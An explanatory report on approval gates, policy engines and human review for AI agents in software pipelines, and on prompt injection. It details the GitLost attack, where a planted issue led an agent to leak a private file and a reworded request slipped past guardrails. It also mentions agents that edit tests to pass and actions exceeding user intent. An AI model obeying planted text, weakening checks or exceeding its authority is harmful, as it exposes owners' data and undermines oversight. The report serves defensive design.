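If the shop had done this, the order format would be no reason to hesitate. An agent could roll back safely on its own, and the outage would last 26 minutes. But an engineer could also decide faster, in perhaps two minutes instead of ten, and the outage would then last 28 minutes. So as long as an engineer is awake, the preparation that makes an autonomous rollback safe also removes most of its time advantage.

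A fixed rule could be faster than either. If the pipeline rolled back whenever payment errors jumped within an hour of a release, there would be no wait for a diagnosis or a decision, and the outage would last 20 minutes. But the pipeline would also roll back when the payment provider was at fault, which would fix nothing. The agent's six-minute diagnosis is worth the delay only if needless rollbacks are common enough or harmful enough.

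### Agents that already repair services alone

Several large companies let agents change production without approving each action, but few report rollbacks separately from other repairs. At Google, an agent called AI Operator handles minor incidents alone and needs approval for critical operations. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say it has run on thousands of incidents, but the time savings they report come from tools that leave the decision to an engineer. Showing engineers a likely cause cut the average time to mitigate an incident by 10 percent, and dashboards that AI assembled for each incident cut it by about 44 percent.

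Microsoft reports far larger gains. In *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows*, AbdulAziz (2026) says that the company's agent handled more than 35,000 incidents autonomously in nine months. For one product, Azure App Service, the average time to mitigate an incident fell from 40.5 hours to 3 minutes. The post does not explain how Microsoft measured this or how many of the incidents involved a rollback. The 40.5-hour average suggests that many incidents had been waiting for someone to look at them, and an agent that acts alone removes that wait.

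*From Reactive to Autonomous* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair Microsoft's cloud network, which has more than 12 million devices and about 3,000 incidents a day. The agents resolved 96.6 percent of qualified incidents without a person, in five minutes on average, compared with 10.2 hours for common incidents before the agents were introduced. They caused no incident in the two most severe classes. In six months, they went from handling 12 categories of incident to 47. These results are the best evidence that autonomous repair can work at scale, but they cover only incidents that the company had judged suitable, and repairing a network is different from rolling back software that has changed its data.

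None of these accounts compares an agent with a fixed rule on the same incidents. The argument for using an agent is that one symptom can have several causes. Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, a guide to the same Azure agent, says the agent might restart a service in one case and give it more capacity in another, depending on the evidence.

In *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared a language model with a fixed runbook, which assigns one repair to each kind of fault. They injected five kinds of fault into a simulated social network, 100 times each. The runbook restored the service in 66 percent of trials and degraded 19.8 percent of the services that had been healthy. The model did slightly worse when it acted directly, restoring 64 percent and degrading 25.6 percent. It did better than the runbook only when it had to choose from five types of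 action, such as restarting a service or rolling back its configuration. It then restored 78 percent and degraded 14.2 percent.

The best results came from a system that first simulated each action and sent the riskier ones to a person. It restored 87.4 percent and degraded 5.2 percent, and the simulation added only about eight seconds. But it sent 35 percent of actions to people, who probably contributed to these results. The model was roughly as capable as GPT-4, and a current one would probably choose better repairs.

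Cai and colleagues then varied how cautious the system was. At the most cautious setting, harm fell from 12 percent to under 2 percent, but people had to review 80 percent of the actions and the recovery rate fell from 94 to 65 percent.

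## How approval gates separate a proposed change from the power to make it

An approval gate should leave the agent unable to make a change until a person approves it or it passes a fixed rule. That depends mostly on who or what holds the production credential, because an agent that holds it can make the change even if it has been told to ask first.

Four gates in current use handle this differently.

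| Gate | What the agent submits | Who or what checks it | Which credential makes the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected branch on GitHub | A pull request | Tests and reviewers | The account that merges |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | A file of requested writes | Fixed filters and a second AI model | The token of a separate job |
| AWS DevOps Agent | One proposed operation | An operator, within limits that AWS sets | Temporary credentials for that operation |
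| Azure SRE Agent | One proposed action | An administrator, if the agent is in Review mode | The agent's own identity or the administrator's |

### Pull requests and protected branches

Software teams developed approval gates for human developers, and they work the same way for agents. One such gate is branch protection, a set of rules that a team attaches to a branch (a named line of development in its repository). Teams usually protect the main branch, so that GitHub accepts changes to it only through pull requests that meet the team's conditions. A team might require that the tests pass, that one or two people approve, and that the owners of sensitive files approve any change to them.

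At 02:10 the shop's agent could push a corrected version of the payment code to a separate branch and open a pull request. GitHub runs the tests, the on-call engineer reads and approves the change, and someone merges it using their own account. The pipeline then deploys the new code with its own credential.

The agent needs only enough access to push its own branch, but on GitHub a token that can push a branch can usually also merge any pull request that meets the rules. If the rules require human approval, the agent is a gated actor. If they require only passing tests, it is an autonomous actor, because it can write and merge a change alone. The team can keep it a proposing agent by having it work in a separate copy of the repository, with no write access to the original.

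An agent could add code to a pull request after the engineer has approved it, unless the team has set GitHub to cancel approvals when new commits arrive. Administrators can also bypass the rules by default, so an agent that runs with an administrator's personal token may be exempt from the gate.

Tests are a weaker check than they seem, because they are usually in the same repository as the code. An agent that cannot make a test pass can edit the test instead, or change which tests run if it can edit workflow files. Being able to make these edits is a form of control-plane authority, even though they arrive as ordinary pull requests. The team can reduce this risk by requiring a named owner to approve changes to tests and workflow files.

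The rules also cover only the branches the team has chosen to protect. Some pipelines start a job whenever anyone pushes to any branch, so an agent's unreviewed code may run with access to whatever secrets that job can read. This is a good reason to keep deployment secrets behind GitHub's separate approval gate for production.

### Buffered writes in GitHub Agentic Workflows

In GitHub Agentic Workflows, software checks the writes an agent requests before a separate job performs them. GitHub calls this approach safe outputs, and it is a middle course between manual approval and a ban on writes. Manual approval requires someone to read every pull request, and GitHub describes it as a bottleneck that defeats the purpose of automation. A ban on writes would leave the agent only able to give advice.

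Suppose the shop uses such a workflow to investigate bug reports and lets it open up to three pull requests per run. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, when a report arrives, the workflow checks the role of the person who triggered it and cleans the report's text before the agent starts. It removes control characters, replaces links to sites the team has not approved, and cuts the text off at half a megabyte.

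The agent then runs with a read-only token in a container, an isolated environment whose firewall lets it reach only approved sites. GitHub keeps other keys out of the container. For example, the agent needs a key to use its language model, but a proxy outside the container holds that key and adds it to each request. An attacker who takes over the agent therefore cannot steal the key, although any program inside the container may still be able to use the model through the proxy.

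To open a pull request, the agent calls a tool that checks the format of the request and adds it to a file. Nothing on GitHub changes yet. When the agent has finished, a detection job gives the file, the proposed code and the original instructions to a second AI model, with a prompt to look for leaked secrets, malicious code and requests outside the workflow's task. The second model has no write permissions and returns only a pass or a fail. A fail ends the workflow before anything is written to GitHub.

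If the proposal passes the check, another job applies fixed limits on the kind and number of writes, strips unwanted content, and makes the changes. GitHub requires each of these jobs to have only the permissions its own writes need, so a job that creates issues cannot change code. A pull request created this way must then meet the same branch protection rules as any other.

An agent can still misuse the writes that the team permits, because a request can be within every limit and still be wrong for the situation. GitHub acknowledges this risk and leaves it to monitoring and periodic review. The detection model might catch such a request, but by default it uses the same AI engine as the agent, so it may miss the same problems. It also reads text that an attacker may have influenced. Pattern-based filters can miss secrets in an unfamiliar format, and a permitted comment can expose private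 information to outsiders.

An agent's memory can also provide a way around the gate, because some workflows keep notes between runs. If an agent handling a stranger's bug report could add to notes that a more trusted run later reads, the stranger's text could influence that run without passing any check. GitHub's specification sorts runs into four levels of trust and keeps separate notes for each level.

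Cloud credentials are outside the system. GitHub lets a workflow request short-lived tokens for cloud providers such as AWS without using safe outputs. If the shop's cloud account lets the workflow assume a deployment role, the workflow could change production directly, within that role's permissions. The program that prepares the workflow prints a reminder to check the cloud provider's trust settings, but the reminder doesn't count as a warning or block the workflow.

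These limits are all set in a file in the repository. GitHub computes a fingerprint of the settings when it prepares the workflow and checks that fingerprint before each run to detect later tampering. But someone who controls the repository can prepare a new workflow with looser settings and a valid fingerprint. GitHub's remedies are branch protection, code review and signed commits, so a team that uses safe outputs still needs a protected main branch.

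### One approval and one credential in AWS DevOps Agent

In June 2026, AWS's agent could open tickets and support cases but could not otherwise change a customer's systems. AWS listed this limit first among its safeguards against prompt injection, because a malicious instruction could not make the agent alter infrastructure it had no tools to change. Customers who turn on the write actions introduced on August 25 no longer have this safeguard in the same form and depend instead on a series of limits on each action.

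The write actions are off by default. To enable them, a customer switches on the feature and registers an action role, a set of permissions the agent can take on temporarily, in each AWS account where it may make changes. AWS's ready-made policy for the role allows every action in all services except nine that manage accounts, identities and access, where it allows only a few read permissions.

Takayama, who tested the feature three days after its release, was struck by how much this allowed compared with the agent's carefully restricted read access. But the AWS guide that Takayama quotes describes the role as a ceiling that the agent never operates at. When the agent proposes an operation and an operator approves it, AWS issues temporary credentials with a session policy, an extra set of limits that applies only to that session. An operation must be allowed by both:

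permissions in effect = (what the role allows) ∩ (what the session policy allows)

If the operator approves adding one network route, the session can add that route and do nothing else, even if the role permits more.

The agent can only include actions in a session policy if they are on AWS's list of supported actions. An action that is not on the list cannot run even if the role allows it and the operator would approve it. In the first test, Takayama deleted the network rule that let an application reach its database. The agent produced a mitigation plan to restore the rule but could not carry it out because the operation was not on the list. In the second test, an application had lost its route to the internet. The agent asked to add the route, Takayama pressed Approve, and the application recovered.

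The failed test matters because the agent can recommend a repair that it is unable to perform. An engineer relying on it during an outage at 02:20 would lose time finding that out, so the shop should try its likely repairs in a test account first.

The agent also refuses three kinds of operation regardless of role or approval. It will not delete resources such as databases and storage buckets; operators must delete those themselves with their own credentials. It will not modify permissions boundaries, which limit the agent itself. And it will not start a new program that has its own role, because the program might be able to do things the agent cannot.

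These refusals come from AWS's software around the agent, while the ready-made policy still permits deletion in most services. A customer who wants a second barrier can write a narrower policy without deletion permissions. AWS would then reject a deletion even if a fault in the agent's software let the request through.

The narrow credential makes sure the agent does what the operator approved, but it doesn't stop the operator from approving the wrong change, and a single wrong route can cut a service off from its customers. AWS attributes every approval and action to the operator in CloudTrail, its audit log, which helps the team reconstruct a mistake afterwards. In Takayama's test, the same person requested and approved the repair, so no second person checked the decision.

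AWS has since added support for longer repairs. According to AWS, an operator can now run a mitigation plan one stage at a time, stop it partway, and roll back its changes, which gives the operator a chance to notice if a stage has made matters worse. A session policy limits only AWS credentials, so it cannot narrow a GitHub token. When the agent acts in an outside service such as GitHub, what it can do depends on the permissions the customer gave the connection.

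### Run modes and permissions in Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's agent has a run mode, which determines whether it needs approval to act, and separate permissions, which determine what it can reach. In Review mode, the agent investigates and then displays a proposed action, such as restarting a service, with buttons to approve or deny it. In Autonomous mode, it acts at once and reports what it did. The customer grants the permissions on groups of Azure resources, and they apply in both modes.

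The person who asks for a repair may not be able to approve it. Microsoft defines a Standard User role for first responders, who can request actions, and an Administrator role for people who can approve them. Azure enforces this on its servers, so a Standard User gets an error even if the web portal lets them click a button reserved for Administrators.

This separation is useful, but it creates a problem for the shop at night. If the on-call engineer is a Standard User, she has to wake an administrator before the agent can roll back. If the shop makes her an administrator, she can approve the rollback herself, but she can also edit the agent's response plans and connect it to new systems. The Administrator role combines data-plane authority over one repair with control-plane authority over the rules for all repairs. The person who created the agent gets this role automatically, and some other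 users with broad Azure access are offered the option to assign it to themselves, so a team should check who holds it.

An approved action normally runs under the agent's managed identity, an Azure account that belongs to the agent. If that identity lacks the necessary permission, the agent asks to use an administrator's. Microsoft then runs the operation with the administrator's credentials and does not keep them afterwards. According to Microsoft, the prompt reads "Approve action" when the agent already has sufficient access and "Grant permissions" when it needs the user's.

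An Azure administrator can approve a single operation that exceeds the agent's own permissions, which an AWS operator cannot do. A team might therefore give the Azure agent's identity read-only access, consider it a read-only analyst, and find that it has changed production with an administrator's credentials. The Azure agent can also make a wider range of changes, since Microsoft says it can run anything available in Azure's command-line tool, while the AWS agent is restricted to a list of supported actions.

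In Review mode, the Approve and Deny buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure. Microsoft says the agent can send emails, post to Teams and query external data sources, among other actions, without a prompt. None of these would take the checkout service down, but the agent could email customers' details from an error log to the wrong person. A team that wants to approve such actions has to add its own rules.

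In the June 2026 documentation, the agent's general setting defaults to Review, but it applies only where nothing more specific is set. Scheduled tasks and incident response plans, which define how the agent handles particular kinds of incident, default to Autonomous. An engineer who sees "Review" on the agent's settings page could reasonably assume that the agent always asks, even when a response plan allows it to restart production services without approval.

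Microsoft's documentation has also changed since March, when it listed Review as the default for response plans. A team that relied on the March version should check each of its plans, since both versions allow an explicit setting.

The June default also conflicts with Microsoft's advice on the same page to use Review for production incidents. The company suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous for the kinds of action the team consistently approves. That is sensible if the team checks each proposal carefully, but people who approve many requests don't always do so. In an account of its first year running the agent in production, Microsoft describes using a human approval gate in front of anything that changes state, which is more protection than customers get if they accept the defaults for response plans.

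### Rules that allow, deny or ask

Asking a person to approve every action is slow, and letting the agent do anything it has permission for is risky. A policy engine is a program that compares each requested action with fixed rules, then allows it, denies it, or escalates it to a person. The same request always gets the same answer, so a team can test the rules in advance.

For the checkout service, the shop might write these rules:

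| Requested action | Condition | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Read the checkout logs | None | Allow |
| Roll back the checkout service | The release left the order format unchanged, and the team has rehearsed the rollback | Allow |
| Roll back the checkout service | Any other case | Ask the on-call engineer |
| Delete orders or edit these rules | None | Deny |
| Anything else | None | Ask the on-call engineer |

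At 02:10 the agent requests a rollback. The new release changed the order format, so the engine escalates the request to the engineer. If the release had kept the old format and the rollback had been rehearsed, the agent could have acted alone.

The engine that decides whether to allow a rollback does not have to hold the deployment credential. A separate program can hold the credential and perform the rollback only after the engine allows it or the engineer approves it. If the agent has a copy of the credential, it can bypass the engine, and the rules have no more force than an instruction in its prompt.

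The facts used to check these conditions also need to come from a trustworthy source. The pipeline can compare the two versions to check whether a release changed the order format, and it can keep its own record of rehearsals. If the agent reports these facts itself, a mistake in its report can get it permission it shouldn't have.

Azure's agent includes a policy engine that lets administrators set allow, ask or deny rules for tools by name. These rules are easy to write but coarse. If one tool can both restart and delete a service, a rule based on the tool's name has to treat both actions the same way.

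Azure gives hooks priority over its other controls. Hooks are checks that an administrator adds before or after a tool call, and each can be an ordinary script or a language model that evaluates the request. If a hook returns "allow," the agent skips all the lower controls, including a rule that denies the action everywhere. An administrator who adds a language model as an extra check may therefore have let it overrule the fixed rules. Azure logs each override, and only administrators can create hooks, but a team that wants a firm ban should make sure that none of its hooks can return "allow" for the banned action. The team can also withhold the permission from the agent's identity.

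On December 1, 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service that checks agents' rules by mathematical proof. Customers define limits for their agents, and the service uses automated reasoning to verify that the agents cannot exceed them (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*). A proof covers every case that its assumptions allow, including cases that no one thought to test. This could be valuable for a long list of rules, where an exception in one can accidentally cancel a ban in another.

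However, a proof cannot establish that the rules are right. Greenlight might prove that an agent never rolls back on its own after a change to the order format, but the shop could still lose orders if the pipeline failed to detect the change. An action the rules permit can also be a bad idea on a particular night.

### Why a model's stated confidence is a weak condition

The canary trial in *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* used a different condition, requiring the agent's stated confidence to be above 0.8. This appeals to teams that want the agent to handle clear cases and ask about doubtful ones, but the confidence score comes from the same model whose judgment the gate is supposed to check.

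A model that has misread the evidence will often misjudge how confident it should be for the same reason. An agent that has settled on the first plausible anomaly, as those in the SREGym tests did, is unlikely to report low confidence.

The threshold is meaningful only if the team has compared past confidence scores with results, and even then an average can mislead. Suppose the agent reports confidence above 0.8 in 90 routine incidents and 10 unusual ones, and is right in 81 of the routine incidents and 4 of the unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is 85 percent, so the threshold appears to work, but the agent is wrong in six of the ten unusual incidents. These numbers are invented, though the diagnosis benchmarks showed similar gaps between easy and hard faults.

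Confidence in a diagnosis is different from confidence that a repair is safe. The agent could be 95 percent sure that the new release broke payments, and correct, yet a rollback could still leave the shop unable to read its recent orders. The rule in the trial required one confidence number but did not specify whether it should refer to the diagnosis or the safety of the repair.

Finally, an attacker who can place text in a log that the agent reads may be able to raise the agent's confidence score for a false diagnosis. A fixed condition, such as the share of traffic on the new version, is harder to manipulate because the pipeline can measure it without using the model.

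Conditions based on information from outside the model are better. Ordinary code can count the files in a change, as in Vercel's merge system, and a simulation like the one Cai and colleagues used gives some evidence of the action's effects. The shop could still use the agent's confidence, but only to escalate a rollback that the other rules would allow when the agent reports that it is unsure. A misleadingly high confidence score then cannot remove any of the other checks.

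## How well human approval catches bad changes

A gate that ends with a person works only if that person notices when a proposal is wrong. Its catch rate is the share of wrong proposals that the approver stops:

catch rate = (wrong proposals stopped) / (all wrong proposals)

Most teams know only their approval rate, the share of proposals that the approver accepts. It is a poor substitute for the catch rate, the share of bad proposals that the approver stops. Suppose two teams each approve 97 of 100 proposals. The first team's agent made three bad proposals, and the approver stopped all three. The second team's agent made 20, and the approver stopped three. The catch rates are 100 and 15 percent, and the second team let 17 bad changes through.

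The catch rate can also mislead on its own, because an approver who rejects everything catches every mistake. A team needs to know both the catch rate and how many good proposals its approver rejects.

### Reviews of agents' pull requests

Much of the research on how people review agents' code uses the AIDev dataset, which covers 932,791 pull requests in 116,211 GitHub repositories, according to *VeeReview* (2026). *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests from the dataset's more popular projects. Of these, 61 percent had no recorded review, 23 percent were reviewed only by AI agents, and people took part in reviewing the other 16 percent.

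That figure is a rough measure of how much people check. The data doesn't capture people who read a change and approve it without commenting, so the true share may be higher. But over a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failing check, rather than evaluations of the code.

In projects that had pull requests from both agents and humans, Duma and colleagues found human participation in 30.1 percent of the agents' pull requests and 30.8 percent of the humans'. People left few traces of review on either kind, so the low rate for agents does not by itself show that people review agents' work less carefully than their colleagues'.

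Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 717 agent pull requests by hand for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, after excluding those on which only bots had commented. Of the 364 merged ones, 79.1 percent had no visible round of feedback and correction. In 15.4 percent, a reviewer either committed a fix or asked for changes that the agent then made. The rest were unclear.

Rejected pull requests are also hard to interpret. Only 35.7 percent of the 353 rejections followed a clear failure by the agent, such as a failing test. Another 31.2 percent had causes like duplicated work or inactivity, and 33.1 percent had no visible reason. Counting every rejection as a catch would therefore overstate how often reviewers catch bad changes.

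Approval rates also vary widely with the sample. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8 percent of agents' pull requests and 91.0 percent of humans', while *VeeReview* cites a study in which 46.41 percent of agents' proposed fixes were rejected. None of these researchers knew which of the merged changes were wrong, so they could not calculate the share of bad changes that reviewers caught, which requires planting errors and checking whether reviewers stop them.

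### An experiment with planted commands

Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97 percent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93 percent. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the company ran an experiment to find out what happens when a command is harmful.

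A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. The company also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI model decides whether the agent may proceed.

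Anthropic published the totals and the number of disagreements, and the other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Model blocked it | Model allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' catch rate was 13.6 percent and the model's was 89 percent.

This is a vendor's study of its own product, published to explain why the product would now ask people for approval less often. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and an engineer responsible for her own payment service would presumably be more careful. On the other hand, the planted commands were obviously dangerous, and many real mistakes are harder to see. The 13.6 percent figure is not a good estimate for production deployments, but it shows that a person who clicks "approve"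 has not necessarily read the request.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without verifying it, may be one reason reviewers approve bad changes. A related problem is complacency, the loss of vigilance in people who monitor a machine that is usually right. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026), a review of 67 sources, cites a study in which researchers judged 48.8 percent of programmers' actions while working with language models to be biased. The study counted 15 categories of bias, so this figure is not a rate of automation bias.

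The planted-command experiment also cannot show whether the testers trusted the machine or stopped reading, because no group of testers saw the same commands from a human colleague. Barnes and colleagues warn that reviewers may trust agents' changes more than they should, but note that there is little research on how developers interpret or override an agent's decisions.

### What lowers the catch rate

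The testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. People who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Many then remove the requests altogether. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of those users had at least one rule broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

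The same thing may happen to whole organizations as agents write more code. DORA, Google's research group on software delivery, based its latest report, *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), on its 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people. Respondents who used AI more also reported more instability, meaning less reliable deployments. Of the ten outcomes in the survey, only individual effectiveness had a stronger link with AI use. The report attributes the instability to AI producing more code, faster, than existing pipelines and manual review gates can handle.

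AI adoption has remained linked to instability for longer than to slow delivery. In the 2024 survey, TechTarget reports, a 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5 percent fall in throughput and a 7.2 percent fall in stability. A year later, throughput had improved but stability had not. The 2026 report includes a calculator in which the share of changes that cause a failure rises from 5 to 6 percent after a company adopts AI, but InfoQ (2026) makes clear that this increase is an assumption in a sample calculation.

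DORA did not measure what reviewers caught, so overloaded reviewers are a plausible but unproven cause of the instability. Weak tests could produce the same pattern. Google Cloud (2025) says that more changes lead to instability without automated testing, version control and fast feedback.

More recent data is mixed. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), a newsletter from the pipeline company CircleCI, draws on 22 million pipeline runs from August. It reports that main branches were breaking less often than at the start of the year, but teams were starting new work much faster than they could review and integrate it. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, which uses data from 22,000 developers, reports that the median time pull requests spend in review increased by 441 percent, compared with a 91 percent increase in Faros' 2025 data. Longer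 review times may only mean that changes wait longer before anyone opens them.

At 02:20, the shop's engineer has only one request to consider, but customers cannot pay while she considers it. She can see the harm from waiting on her screen, while the harm from a bad rollback would appear later, when the shop tried to open the night's orders. None of these studies measured approvals in that situation, but she would probably lean toward approving, especially if she saw the agent's proposal before forming her own view. Barnes and colleagues add that if it is unclear whether the agent or the engineer is in charge, the repair may be delayed or the two may take conflicting actions.

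Large changes are hard to check. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a finding that projects merge agents' larger changes less often. The same work found that reviewers had abandoned many of the rejected pull requests, so the lower merge rate may not be a sign of caution. Automatic approval systems like Vercel's and Intercom's leave large changes to people, who may then spend their review time on the changes where they are most likely to miss something.

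Finally, the approver often relies on an explanation written by the agent that made the change. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) found that the clarity of a pull request's text was among the best predictors of whether a project would accept it. This makes some sense with human authors, since a developer who explains a change clearly has probably understood it, but a language model can write a clear explanation of an incorrect change.

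Reviewers can sometimes catch this. Duma and colleagues cite a study in which projects were less likely to accept agents' pull requests if the description did not match the code. But an accurate description can still leave out what matters. If the shop's agent wrote "The previous version ran for three weeks without payment errors, so rolling back is low risk," the first half would be true, but the engineer would learn nothing about the order format.

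### Remedies

The obvious response to approval fatigue is to ask people less often, and only about decisions that deserve thought. Claude Code's users reject 3 percent of permission prompts but 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval. They clearly engage more with plans, although many rejections may reflect a preference for another approach rather than an error in the plan. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who lets auto mode handle all his own coding but goes back to approving each action when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request for him.

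Reducing the number of prompts would not be enough by itself, because even the testers who had seen few prompts missed about 83 percent of the dangerous commands. The remaining prompts also have to be ones that the approver has a reason to read.

A team can require approval from someone other than the person who asked for the change. The requester wants the task finished and has often watched the agent work toward it, so a second person is more likely to question whether the change should happen. However, none of the studies above tested this, and the second person will know less about the task. The rule can also fail when an agent opens the pull request from its own account, because the developer who requested the change may then look like an independent reviewer. The team should check how its code host treats that case.

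Showing the approver exactly what will happen takes little effort and probably helps. Auto mode's reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because they could lead it to a bad decision. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls to the reviewing model's input, the model did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. Human approvers might also decide better if they read the action before the agent's reasons.

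But the testers saw the exact text of a dangerous command, and 86 percent approved it. An approver needs to see the consequences, which may not be obvious from the command alone. For the shop, a useful prompt would draw on the pipeline's records to show that the rollback replaces the new checkout version with the old one, and that nobody has tested whether the old version can read the orders placed since 02:00.

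Planting known errors is the only one of these remedies that measures the catch rate directly. A team can do what the research vendor did and occasionally show approvers a bad proposal that cannot run even if approved. An approver who catches all of ten planted errors could still have a true catch rate as low as 74 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, and it takes about 30 straight catches to raise that lower bound to 90 percent. Planted errors also tend to be more obvious than real ones, so the test probably overstates how many real errors approvers catch. A team should not plant errors during an outage, when a false proposal could delay the repair.

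A second model has produced the best results as a reviewer, and it does not tire. Auto mode's block rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, an earlier version blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones.

That version did worse on real mistakes than the current one did on planted commands. It missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent.

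In actual use, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions. Its safety systems had already flagged all of these sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Requiring both the model and a person to approve each command would have raised the catch rate in the experiment only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, because the testers stopped just six of the 116 commands that the model allowed. A person would also have had to review every request.

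### Is human approval a formality?

For routine prompts late in a long session, it nearly is. An approver who stops one dangerous command in 20 mostly adds delay.

The best argument for human approval is that a person may know things that a model cannot find in the request. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asked the agent to clean up a pull request had not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history. The person who gave the instruction knows what it was meant to cover. Similarly, the developers in Cynthia and colleagues' study often knew of constraints that the AI reviewer could not see.

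An approval rate also leaves out the changes reviewers make before accepting a pull request. In half of the merged pull requests where Peralta and colleagues found that a reviewer was involved, the reviewer had committed changes before the merge. Reviewers' interventions commonly dealt with missing tests, pipeline settings or project conventions.

Anthropic's experiment is the strongest evidence against human approval, but the company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This advice is reasonable if the approver knows the service and has time to examine the change. An engineer from another team who is covering the shop's checkout for one night may know nothing about the order format, and her approval would probably add little to a second model's check.

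## How an agent without write access can be attacked

An approval gate checks the changes an agent asks to make, so it doesn't protect an agent that only reads and reports. An outsider can still attack such an agent by planting text where the agent will read it. The attacker may want the agent to give a false report, leak private data or run up a large bill for its owner, and none of these requires permission to change code.

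### Why a model obeys text it was meant to analyze

When the shop's agent reviews a pull request, the software around the model assembles one long text that starts with the team's instructions, followed by the pull request's title and description, the changed code, and whatever the agent's tools return. Markers show which parts came from the team, and developers train models to give those parts more weight. But no software outside the model enforces this weighting, so the model may follow a sentence in the description if it looks enough like an instruction.

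Databases had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, someone typed a database command into a web form, and the website passed it to the database as part of its own query. Developers fixed this by sending the query and the user's input separately, so that the database never runs the input as a command. Sasi Levi, head of research at the AI security company Noma, says in SC Media's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows* that natural language has no such clean boundary between data and instructions. A reader commenting on InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) adds that the agent is supposed to act on some of what users write. A bug report, for example, asks someone to look into a bug, so an agent that ignored every request in it couldn't do its job.

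A pipeline agent reads a lot of text that its owner did not write.

| Text | Who can put words into it |
|---|---|
| Issues and comments | Anyone with an account, if the repository is public |
| A pull request's title, description and code | Anyone who can open a pull request |
| Project instruction files for AI agents | The same people, if the agent loads the pull request's version of the file |
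| Test and build logs | Whoever wrote the code that printed the message |
| Production logs | Customers, if error messages include what they typed |
| Libraries and web pages | Their authors |

Making the repository private removes only some of these attack routes. For example, the checkout service's error log might still include the delivery note from a failed order, and any customer can write one.

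A person looking at the same material may not see the planted text. Microsoft (2026) observed injection attempts in public repositories whose AI workflows came from several vendors. In one case, the attacker put the instructions in a hidden comment inside an issue. Browsers do not display such comments, but the model receives the raw text, which includes them.

### Three conditions for stealing data

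An attacker can corrupt an agent's report just by placing text where the agent will read it. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the software developer Simon Willison lists three conditions for stealing data, which he calls the "lethal trifecta": the agent has access to private data, it reads text that an attacker can influence, and it can send information out. He was writing about an attack on agents that use GitHub's official tool server, in which a stranger's issue in a public repository could make an agent reveal private information about the person it was working for.

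An agent can meet all three conditions without permission to change code. The shop's analyst already meets two, because the checkout logs are private and contain text from customers. If it can also comment on a public issue or contact outside websites, an attacker may get whatever it can read. The attacker gets nothing if the analyst's only output is a file that only the engineer opens.

Microsoft's stricter guidance is to treat a workflow that processes untrusted GitHub content as high-risk if it also has access to secrets, file-reading tools, or an outside communication channel. By that standard, the analyst is high-risk even if its report never leaves the company. This is a sensible default because a team can easily overlook an outside channel, or add one later without thinking of it as a security decision.

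### GitLost

In July 2026, Noma published an attack that relied on all three conditions. As Levi describes in *GitLost*, the target was a workflow in GitHub Agentic Workflows that started whenever someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and text and replied with a comment. It could also read other repositories in the same organization, including private ones.

Noma's researchers opened an issue in a public repository, worded it like a routine request from a sales executive, and included a question about a file in a private repository. After the issue was assigned, the agent fetched the file and posted its contents in a public comment. The attack required no access to the organization and no programming skill.

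The model did not comply at first, so Levi varied the request until a one-word change got it past the guardrails. According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), the model then treated the request as part of its existing task. Expert Insights identifies the model as GitHub Copilot, but the workflow file reproduced in MCP Directory's *GitLost* specifies Claude Opus 4.6.

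The agent never exceeded its permissions. Its repository credential was read-only, and the one write it could request was a comment, which GitHub's safe outputs allowed. MCP Directory points out that these limits restricted which repositories the agent could read and what kind of write it could request, but did not check whether a comment contained text from a private repository. Filters for passwords and keys would not have helped much, since an ordinary project file contains nothing that looks like a password.

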